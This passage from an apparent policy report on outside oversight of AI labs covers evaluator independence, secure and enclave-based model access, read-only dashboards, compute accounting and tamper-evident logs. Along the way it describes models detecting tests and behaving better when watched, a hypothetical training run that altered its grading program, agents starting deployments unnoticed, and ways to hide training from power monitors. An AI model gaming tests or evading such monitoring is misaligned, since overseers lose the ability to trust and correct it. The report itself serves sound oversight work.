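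Accenture was already a major business partner of Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The public letter in which evaluators demanded control of their findings, published on the day of the new announcement, also sets minimum conditions for independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three of them: AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture doesn't meet the second condition because of its existing business with Anthropic.

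Anthropic argues that Accenture is a good choice because it knows how businesses use AI. Accenture's size may also offer some protection against capture. Even if Anthropic's whole billion dollars went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, and it would lose more money from a scandal over a false report. But Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, which is probably a larger interest than the evaluation fee, and a report that Claude is unsafe would directly hurt that business. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also evaluate other developers. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but gives it a reason to be known throughout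 the industry as easy to work with.

Faculty could still do honest work. Anthropic could reduce doubt about that work by letting METR, which takes no money from Anthropic, recheck a random fifth of Faculty's conclusions and publish how often the two disagreed.

### Assessors who depend on access instead of money

METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR also depends on AI companies for access. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that allowed Anthropic to review and edit the summary, Tom's Guide reports, although METR approved the final text. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report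 in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But a captured assessor would get the emphasis wrong, and readers can't check for that without seeing the earlier draft.

There is also good evidence against capture. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey on how people used the model had too few respondents and too coarse questions to be much use in judging the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. A thoroughly captured assessor would be very unlikely to have published that review in May, and Anthropic gave METR its widest access yet in October. This suggests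 that METR has not lost its place by criticizing Anthropic, though one case can't rule out milder pressure.

Assessors' career hopes may be a larger problem than money, because so few people can do this work. An assessor's likely next employer is a lab, and many assessors have friends, former colleagues or partners at one. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Disclosure is easy and should extend to job talks, since an assessor who is negotiating with OpenAI has a conflict before signing anything. A one-year ban on joining the assessed company would be stronger, but it would make assessing less attractive to people who could take the lab job now, unless the assessor's employer paid for the lost year.

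The shortage of experts creates another risk. METR works with several leading companies, which lets it compare them. But if METR adopted a mistaken view of what counts as normal, it would apply that view at every company it visits, and few other organisations would have the expertise to notice.

### Government evaluators

Governments have other interests at stake with AI companies, even when the law gives them access and they don't need the companies' fees or invitations. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, point out that every US institution able to evaluate frontier models sits in the executive branch. That branch also buys the models. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. The executive branch also controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases.

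Dillingham and colleagues worry most about secret loyalties, meaning training that makes a model favour a particular person or group. Executive agencies have good reason to look for a hidden loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for one that favours the executive itself. A company might even add such a bias without being told to, in the hope of quicker approvals. They propose an independent technical team under Congress that would test the models government offices use. Congress has interests too, and a majority from the president's party might not want to look very hard. But an evaluator under a different branch would at least have different interests from the executive's, which is the same logic as using engineering colleges for the backchecks.

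A government can also exclude other governments' evaluators. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on giving American models to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, and the institute then regained early access for safety tests. While the block lasted, the institute's independence from the AI companies was of little use.

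### Where the older cases mislead

Gujarat's backchecks relied on repeatable measurements, which AI oversight mostly lacks. Two people who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that one of them cheated or did poor work. But assessors who read the same transcripts may honestly disagree about whether a model was deceiving anyone, and a bonus for agreement would reward them for guessing what their colleagues will say. Backchecks would better suit narrower questions, such as how many staged attempts a monitor caught.

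Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity. No American agency routinely uses a comparable power against AI companies, so more truthful reports from METR, even alarming ones, might change a lab's behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

A more worrying difference from older industries is that the AI model itself may evade the overseer. A car can detect that it is on a test stand only if an engineer writes software for that purpose. AI models sometimes detect tests without such help, and one could behave better during a test without anyone at the company intending it. The company and the assessor would then both be deceived, and changing the assessor's pay or employer would not help them find out.

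## Examining a model without taking a copy

A model that behaves better whenever it detects a test can pass any number of tests. To catch this, an assessor may have to look at the calculations behind the model's answers. Companies resist this because it seems to bring the assessor closer to the weights. Controlled examination is meant to avoid this conflict. The assessor sends a question or a program to the model, which runs on machines the company controls, and only the answer leaves those machines.

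### Levels of access

With black-box access, an assessor sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds partial information about how the model produced them, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the assessor can examine the whole model, including its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. Researchers disagree about which category includes reading the model's written reasoning and which includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples.

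Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. This may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't say what these phrases mean in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose an access level for each phrase:

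| Level | What the assessor gets | Phrase in the EU Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | The state of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | More innovative processes | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

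This matching is the researchers' own interpretation, so a company could still claim that access to prompts and outputs alone is "appropriate" for its strongest model. Charnock and colleagues also treat time as part of access. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would be too little time to make much use of white-box access.

### Which questions need deeper access

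Black-box access is often enough to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, as long as the assessor gets a version without refusals or filters. If the model fails, its written reasoning can help show whether it lacked the ability or held back. It is harder to tell whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge or only trained the model not to mention it. The assessor may need to fine-tune the model briefly to see whether the knowledge returns.

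Apollo Research (2026) argues that assessors need white-box access because a model can recognise a test without its written reasoning showing this. With that access, assessors could use steering, which means altering the model's activations while it runs. If they suppress the activity associated with being tested and the model starts to misbehave, it probably behaved well earlier only because it recognised the test.

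More access to a model doesn't always help an auditor. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make, and how far into a model they could see. Extra queries and larger auditors mattered more than access for measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four open language models, seeing one layer of activations was crucial, but seeing additional layers wasn't.

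The classifiers in these experiments were tiny, so the exact results may not carry over to frontier models. But a company that refuses to give an assessor access to every layer could instead offer one layer and many more queries, which for some questions would work almost as well.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI with input from 39 experts and support from Google, rates the security risks of each kind of access. A risk is high if the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, medium if it meaningfully helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings; a dash means the risk was considered not applicable.

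| Access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of its methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

RUSI considers the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall. An assessor who fine-tunes a model could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden weakness, so the company should provide a separate copy on its own machines and delete it afterwards.

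The high rating for theft by someone who reads internals is less informative, because RUSI put activations and weights in the same row. RUSI's stated reason for the rating is that somebody could take the weights directly. An assessor who can read activations but cannot open the weights file should pose a much smaller risk. RUSI calls all its ratings indicative, and they rest more on expert judgement than on recorded attacks, since companies disclose few incidents.

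### A secure room

The simplest design needs little new technology. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries routinely use for visiting auditors, including document rooms, escorts, personnel screening and accounts that expire automatically. An AI company could combine them like this:

1. The company vets the assessor and opens a temporary account with access to the agreed model and records.
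2. The assessor leaves phones and laptops outside and works at a terminal with no internet connection and no way to attach a storage device.
3. Inside the room, the assessor may prompt the model, read transcripts and run programs on its activations. The weights stay on a server elsewhere, and the terminal only displays results.
4. The assessor selects the notes and results to take out, and a reviewer checks them for sensitive material.
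5. The account expires, and the company keeps a record of the session.

The room lets an assessor follow a hunch without asking permission for each step, but the company can see every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust fully when the evaluators lack privacy. A company that knows the test questions might train its next model on them, even by accident, and that model's score would then reveal little about it.

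### A remote interface for approved analyses

The assessor can also work remotely and send the company an analysis. The company approves it, runs it on its own machines and returns the result. In spring 2026 Anthropic tried this with customer conversations, which are sensitive for different reasons than weights but need the same kind of protection.

Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Researchers wrote questions, such as what type of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answered each one for every conversation. A tool then grouped the answers into categories. After a legal and privacy review, the researchers saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but otherwise had no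 say in the findings.

The groups learned things that Anthropic says it would not have thought to study. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly to hide how users got around safeguards. It told the researchers which categories it had changed or removed and why.

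The pilot also exposed a serious weakness. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and the researchers couldn't notice this because they couldn't read the conversations. Anthropic had them practise on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but people use Claude differently, and some questions that worked there failed on the real data. Someone cleared to read the conversations could have checked 200 random ones on site to estimate the error rate.

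Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run. It excluded its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the findings don't cover much of how businesses use Claude. An overseer looking for rare misbehaviour would need a different method, because one alarming conversation in 250,000 is 0.0004% of the total and would go unnoticed within a category.

### A protected processor

A protected processor, also called a secure enclave, encrypts the data it holds in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) uses one to hide the company's weights from the assessor and the assessor's questions from the company.

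The method depends on hardware attestation, in which a processor provides signed proof of which software it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs these hashes together with a fresh number from the assessor, so no one can reuse an old proof.

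The assessor also has to know what the fingerprints should be. If the software is public and always builds into exactly the same file, the assessor can build it independently and compare. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. The company or the assessor rents the protected machine. Whoever does so can switch it off but gets no other privilege.
2. Both check the attestation before they send anything.
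3. The company uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The assessor uploads the questions and the code that analyses the answers.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either side may black out secret passages if a program confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the machine runs the test and releases the agreed results to the agreed recipients. The operator then shuts the machine down.

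Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of this method in August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Both institutes only sent prompts and read outputs, so neither examined the model's internals.

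The pilot kept Google's weights inside Google's cloud, but it fell short of the design in three ways. First, rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Second, the enclave's operating system has public source code, but each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders could not check its published fingerprint by building an identical copy. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The method depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent.

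Attestation alone doesn't show that the model in the enclave is the one the company uses, because the company could load a better-behaved version. To rule this out, the assessor needs a fingerprint of the weights from the servers in daily use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed test results that would let users check that they are talking to a compliant model.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

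*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, would extend enclaves to white-box questions. It combines protected hardware, a standard interface that gives assessors signals from inside the model without revealing its weights, and a controlled exit for data that limits how much anyone could extract. Companies could choose among three layouts that divide trust differently. The proposal describes the hardware as ready for use, but somebody still has to build and test the interface.

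Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested part of a similar design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight processors. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the protection added 33.4% to the running time when Pour Demain read the model's activations, and 6.7% without the activation-reading tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave computing, so they have an interest in a low figure.

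The tool causes the difference because it changes how the model runs. A graphics processor normally replays a recorded sequence of operations for each word, on a single instruction from the main processor. The tool has to turn the recording off, so the main processor sends hundreds of separate instructions, and the enclave encrypts all that traffic. In their most detailed timings, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. The tool alone therefore more than tripled the time. A better tool could record every layer except those the assessor wants to read, though nobody had built one when they wrote.

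None of this has shown that enclaves work for white-box tests of the largest closed models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one graphics processor, and Trask and colleagues say that models with trillions of weights will need clusters of protected machines. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute that used GPT-2, an old public model. Tinfoil (2026) looked for existing measurements of the slowdown and found only one paper covering more than a single processor of Nvidia's previous generation, and none covering the current generation.

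Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, which is probably not the main obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

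### How much a thousand summaries carry

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each and 100 layers. Each layer produces 10,000 numbers, of two bytes each, for every token, which is a word or part of one. An assessor studies 1,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens. The full activations would take up:

100 × 10,000 × 2 × 5,000 × 1,000 = 10^13 bytes

That is ten times the size of the model, so no exit limit that protects the weights could let the raw activations out. But the assessor could average one layer's activations over each transcript and take out only the averages:

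10,000 × 2 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^7 bytes

These thousand summaries come to 20 megabytes, or one fifty-thousandth of the model. If the exit lets out no more than that, a malicious program can smuggle out at most 20 megabytes of weights, however it disguises them. Stealing the whole model this way would take 50,000 assessments.

The limit doesn't protect training methods, which would easily fit into 20 megabytes. If the assessor's program instead returned one two-byte score per transcript, such as how strongly the activations suggest deception, the total would be two kilobytes, less than a page of text. A company could reasonably release scores by default and summaries only when someone disputes a score.

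### Many small answers

Answers that are harmless individually can together leak information about a model. Charnock and colleagues warn that an assessor could work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities it returns. RUSI lists slow, cumulative extraction among the risks of ordinary prompting. Two assessors could also pool their results.

The company can respond by limiting the total output over the whole contract, as well as the size of each answer. It can also round the probabilities and check the queries for suspicious patterns. These measures reduce the risk, but a company could set the total so low that an assessor reaches the limit just as they find something. The two sides should therefore agree on the limit before the work starts and have a neutral person decide on extensions.

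### Broken hardware

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that attestation fails if a chip's secrets leak. In 2018 academic researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from an earlier Intel enclave. In 2025 others did the same with newer Intel technology, using an attack called TEE.fail that tapped the memory of a machine in their possession.

If the enclave sits in the company's own building, an attack that requires possession of the machine threatens the assessor more than the company. The assessor never touches the machine, but the company's staff could in principle read the assessor's questions or forge the attestation. The exit limit also protects the company's weights, provided it runs on a separate machine. According to Irregular, an AI security firm, RAND strongly recommends protected processors for weights at its two highest security levels. A company that follows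 this advice will depend on the hardware even without assessors.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

Like METR's checklist, an approved analysis answers only the questions its author thought to ask. Companies that review every program will tend to favour familiar ones, and waiting for approval discourages assessors from following up something odd. Trask and colleagues' method is especially rigid because both sides must approve the code before each run.

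A secure room is better for exploring, because the assessor can try twenty ideas in an afternoon and the company reviews only what leaves the room. An enclave is better for checking whether something the assessor has already found recurs in later models, because the test stays secret and nobody has to travel. Both designs help only with models the assessor has heard of.

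## Read-only dashboards of training and deployment decisions

A read-only dashboard would show overseers every current training run and every place where a model is in use, without letting them change anything. Its data would come live from the systems where staff make training and deployment decisions, such as the software that assigns chips to a project or records an approval.

By contrast, a person chooses what goes into a report. In the hypothetical restricted project, the leader's two-page report was accurate but left out the altered grading program. A log records single events, such as an engineer opening a file at 14:05, and a large company produces millions of entries. The dashboard shows the current state that results from those events, so a director can read it in a minute.

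### A dashboard for one training run

This is roughly what a dashboard could have shown about the hypothetical project on the morning of the board's vote:

| Field | What the overseer reads | System that supplies it | Why it reveals no method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Internal research; no release planned | Project register, which staff fill in by hand | It describes the model's use, not its training |
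| Compute used | 60–80% of the approved budget | Software that assigns chips to jobs | A total doesn't show what the chips computed |
| Stage | Reinforcement learning | Training software, which labels each saved version | Many developers go through the same broad stages |
| Safety tests | Five due, two done | Testing platform | It names the tests without giving the questions |
| Exceptions | Sabotage test postponed; the project's leader approved this | Approval system | It names a rule and a person |
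| Where in use | The project only; all engineers from Monday | Software that controls who can query the model | It lists teams without their prompts or the answers |
| Open incidents | One, in the category "interfered with grading" | Incident tracker, partly filled in by hand | A category leaves out the task and the grader's code |

The last four rows would have given any director a reason to postpone the vote. But the final row depends on somebody reporting the incident, which the team had treated as an ordinary bug. Software could open an incident whenever a grading program changes during a run, and the company could require someone outside the project to close it.

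The exceptions row is more reliable if an exception takes effect only once it is entered. For example, if the access software blocks engineers from using a model until it has passed every test or somebody has signed an exception, the leader can't grant an exception without creating the record. The purpose row is the least reliable because somebody typed it months ago, but an overseer can at least compare it with the list of teams now using the model.

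### What "read-only" protects

The safest arrangement is to copy the values chosen for the dashboard to a separate server and give overseers accounts only there. A hacker who stole an overseer's password could then read the dashboard but couldn't stop a run, approve an exception or reach the training cluster.

Read-only access doesn't stop a viewer from photographing the screen, remembering it, or combining fields that are harmless on their own. Suppose the display gave an exact running total of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). A viewer who noted 4 million on the day reinforcement learning began and 10 million on the day it ended would know that the company had used 60% of the run's compute on that stage, which rivals would also like to know. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic considers information about its compute and training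 commercially sensitive.

Rounding hides most of this, but a live display reveals a little each time a value crosses a boundary. If the field changes from "40–60%" to "60–80%", the viewer knows that the true figure was about 60% that day. Updating the field once a month would make that inference less precise. Incidents, exceptions and new uses should appear immediately, because an overseer may need to act on them the same day. If the company's policy requires a test once a run passes a certain amount of compute, the display can flag the crossing immediately while keeping the total approximate.

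Different overseers also need different views. A safety liaison could see everything about one project, a director could see overdue tests, exceptions and incidents across the company, and an embedded assessor could see the fields relevant to the assessment. But no view should hide a project's existence. If an assessor can open only 11 of 14 projects, the display should show that three more exist and list a contact for questions about them.

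The company should record who views what on the dashboards, to discourage idle browsing and help trace leaks. But a project's leader could use these records to find out which training run an assessor has started to worry about, so the security team should hold the records and open them only to investigate a suspected leak.

### Automated air monitors in China

A dashboard's main weakness is that the company under oversight supplies the data. Some of the best evidence on how much automation helps comes from China, where the central government relied on local officials to report air pollution.

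Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied what happened when China automated its air pollution monitoring. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) explains that they used news reports to find the exact day of the change in 123 cities, which had 654 monitoring stations, and compared the readings before and after. There is no reason for the air to get dirtier on the day a city changes its reporting system, so a sudden jump in the readings suggests that officials had been understating pollution.

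Reported concentrations of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The estimates were positive in more than 70% of the cities but statistically significant in only 33 of them, so the evidence of manipulation is much stronger for the country as a whole than for any particular city. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the public acted on the better figures.

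An AI company should likewise fill in the compute, stage and current-use fields directly from its machines. A company set on deceiving its overseers, as Volkswagen was, could falsify machine data too, but it would need engineers to write the software and keep quiet. Purpose and many incidents will still need a person's judgement, since no sensor measures whether a model meant to cheat. The display should mark those fields as hand-entered.

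Automation can also shift the temptation to whoever maintains the equipment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examines a later reform that transferred control of Chinese monitoring stations from local governments to outside firms chosen by the central government. Local governments then bought significantly more from the firms assigned to monitor them. After these purchases, reported pollution fell, and so did enforcement against nearby polluters. If a contractor maintains an AI company's dashboard, overseers should therefore find out what else the company buys from that contractor.

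### The data link to nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has operated a read-only feed from reactors since the early 1990s. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the agency received readings from the plant by telephone. The NRC's *Emergency Response Data System* (2022) says the calls were too slow and contained too many errors, which led experts to pursue problems that didn't exist.

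Before designing a replacement, the NRC defined its own role in an emergency, which was mainly to monitor the plant's operator and make sure outside authorities got sound advice on protecting the public. It then chose the readings it needed for that role. For a boiling-water reactor, there are 23 kinds, covering the coolant, emergency cooling, containment, radiation and weather. An AI company could choose its dashboard's fields the same way, starting from what its overseers have to decide.

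The plant's computer sends new values every 15 seconds. Only the plant can open the connection to the NRC. Each value has a quality tag that distinguishes good readings from doubtful or missing ones. A dashboard should do the same, so that a field goes blank when its feed fails instead of showing last week's value. The NRC tests the link with every operating plant each quarter, and plants must give 30 days' notice of changes that could disrupt the transmission. State officials can see data only from their own emergency zone, and the system keeps an audit log of what users do.

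The NRC also advises plants on which sensor to use. For water flow, it prefers the one furthest downstream, just before the water enters the reactor. The equivalent for an AI company is to measure compute at the chips rather than rely on the project's plan. The NRC also prefers sensors with the widest range, even if they are less precise in normal conditions. A dashboard whose top band was "over 80% of budget" would have too narrow a range, because a run at three times its budget would look the same as one that was nearly finished.

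AI companies shouldn't copy the rule for when the link is turned on. A plant has to activate it within an hour of declaring an "Alert" or a more serious emergency, and doesn't have to send earlier readings. Since the plant declares the emergency, it decides when its overseer starts receiving data, although the NRC now encourages plants to transmit all the time. Nobody in the restricted project thought there was an emergency, so under this rule the link would have stayed off.

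A feed also shows only what somebody chose to include. None of the NRC's readings measures how much steel is left in a reactor's lid, so the link would not have directly exposed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The rule also does not cover plants that have shut down, and the NRC let the closed Vermont Yankee plant drop its link over the state's objections (VTDigger, 2015). A rule that covered only active training runs would remove a model from the dashboard when training ended, which may be when staff begin to use it.

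The NRC still requires a telephone line alongside the data link, because it can't tell from the readings alone what the operators are doing. Similarly, an AI dashboard can show that a test is overdue, but someone has to be available to explain why.

### A run that nobody registered

Suppose a project's leader rents chips from a cloud provider and starts a training run without entering it in the company's register. The dashboard would show nothing unusual, but the provider charges for every chip, so its invoice would include the hidden run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, lists billing records as one of those ways.

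An overseer can compare the invoices with the dashboard. Say the company pays for 20,000 chips for 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. Serving customers takes 7.2 million, registered training runs and internal use take 5.0 million, and chips are idle or under repair for 1.0 million.

14.4 − 7.2 − 5.0 − 1.0 = 1.2 million chip-hours

The gap equals almost 1,700 chips running all month, and somebody must have authorised the payment. The overseer should get the invoices directly from the providers and check them against the company's payments, in case the leader used an undisclosed provider. The check also assumes that nobody altered the usage records, which a tamper-evident log can help establish.

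The gap will never be zero. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which an operator accounts for enough chip-hours to rule out a large hidden run. If the smallest run that worries overseers needs 2 million chip-hours, an unexplained 1.2 million a month would be enough in under two months. A gap of 0.1 million a month would take 20 months, though it could easily hide a small experiment. A gap also doesn't prove that a manager hid anything. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly have started a small deployment without any human knowing.

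A more careful leader would charge the hidden run to a registered project so that the totals matched. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that cloud providers train software to recognise different kinds of work and use it to check what customers declare, but warned that this is harder when a customer disguises the work.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a check that compares the electric current a chip draws with recordings of declared jobs. It worked when the recordings covered every declared job. The check could not tell hidden training from work unrelated to AI, because both looked equally unfamiliar. This limitation matters less for a dashboard, because an overseer would want to know about any large unregistered job. But frontier training uses many chips, and nobody appears to have shown that the check works on a cluster.

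A company that owns its data centre isn't billed by a provider for chip-hours, but it still draws electricity. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated using a meter outside the operator's control to detect this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

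They then tried eight ways to hide a run. Only one defeated the method: making the amount of work vary extremely from step to step. The strongest version of this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, it also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result this way.

All of this comes from simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. The meter would probably be most useful at a data centre that the company says only serves customers. At a site that already trains registered models, an overseer could easily mistake the rhythm of a hidden training run for that of a registered one.

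## Tamper-evident logs of access to weights and training systems

An overseer can check usage records against invoices or read every transcript from a random day, but these checks work only if nobody has edited the records. A tamper-evident log lets the overseer detect any later change or deletion.

A tamper-evident log is meant to expose changes to its records. It can't prevent them, because a company can always change or wipe files on its own disks. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log for cases where the suspected party also keeps the records. They considered it impractical to stop that party from destroying or altering the records, so they aimed to guarantee detection.

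An access log is narrower than a general activity record, which might hold every command, message and model output in the company. It records only the times a person or AI agent opens, copies, changes or runs a protected asset, such as a weights file or the software that controls training. This keeps the log short enough to search and excludes employees' conversations.

### What one entry records

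An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Person or agent | A named engineer, using the deployment software | Whether the engineer belonged to the project |
| Asset | Weights of model M, saved version 7 | Which model the access concerned |
| Action | Load onto internal servers | Whether someone ran the model, copied it or altered it |
| Approval | Entry 41,207, signed by two managers | Who agreed, and whether they did so beforehand |
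| Time | 3 March, 14:05:22, from the log server's clock | Whether the engineer was at work |
| Bytes moved | One terabyte, all within the cluster | Whether a whole copy could have left |

If an AI agent accessed the weights or training systems, the log entry should also name the employee who started the agent, so that an overseer has someone to question.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording approvals and waivers as separate entries, each with its owner, reasons, scope and conditions. This makes backdating harder, because the log fixes the order of entries. If a manager approves Tuesday's access on Thursday, the approval appears after the access in the log, whatever date the manager enters.

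A log like this could have exposed the altered grading program in the hypothetical restricted project, but only if the company had already been treating that program as a protected asset. The entry would have listed the training run as the agent, the grading program as the asset and "change" as the action, with the approval field left blank.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An overseer who keeps only a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has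 changed.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The software hashes the first entry, then hashes each new entry together with the previous hash, so the latest hash depends on every entry so far. If somebody changes entry 3, its hash and every later hash change, and the final hash no longer matches the one an overseer wrote down.

Hash chains are slow to check because an overseer confirming one old entry has to work through every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving one entry was included in a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data, whereas their design needed three kilobytes.

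### A Merkle tree with eight entries

They achieved this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. Suppose a log has eight entries. Let h1 be the hash of entry 1, h12 the hash of h1 and h2 together, and h1234 the hash of h12 and h34 together. The single hash at the top is the root:

```
                  root
             /            \
         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
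      h12     h34      h56     h78
     /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

An assessor who already holds the root wants to check that entry 3 is in the log. The company sends entry 3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The assessor then does four calculations:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root.

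If they match, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the assessor read it, because the company could not have found a false entry that produced the same root. The assessor also hasn't seen the other seven entries, which may concern projects the assessor isn't cleared for.

Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one hash. Thirty doublings of a single entry give 2^30, or about 1.07 billion entries. So for a log of a billion entries, the proof takes up:

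30 × 32 = 960 bytes

Crosby and Wallach's proofs were larger because a working system adds some other data. Their prototype could add 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day.

The assessor can also check that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, so its root was the hash of h1234 and h56, and has eight today. To prove that it has only added entries, the company sends h1234, h56 and h78. The assessor hashes h1234 with h56 and should get yesterday's root. The assessor then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, hashes h1234 with that, and should get today's root.

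Both roots depend on the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries are unchanged. If somebody had altered entry 3 overnight, the company could not have found three hashes that produced both roots. According to *RFC 9162*, a technical specification for such logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, this kind of proof needs at most one hash more than the tree has levels. A log of a billion entries would need at most 31 hashes.

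### Why someone outside must hold the root

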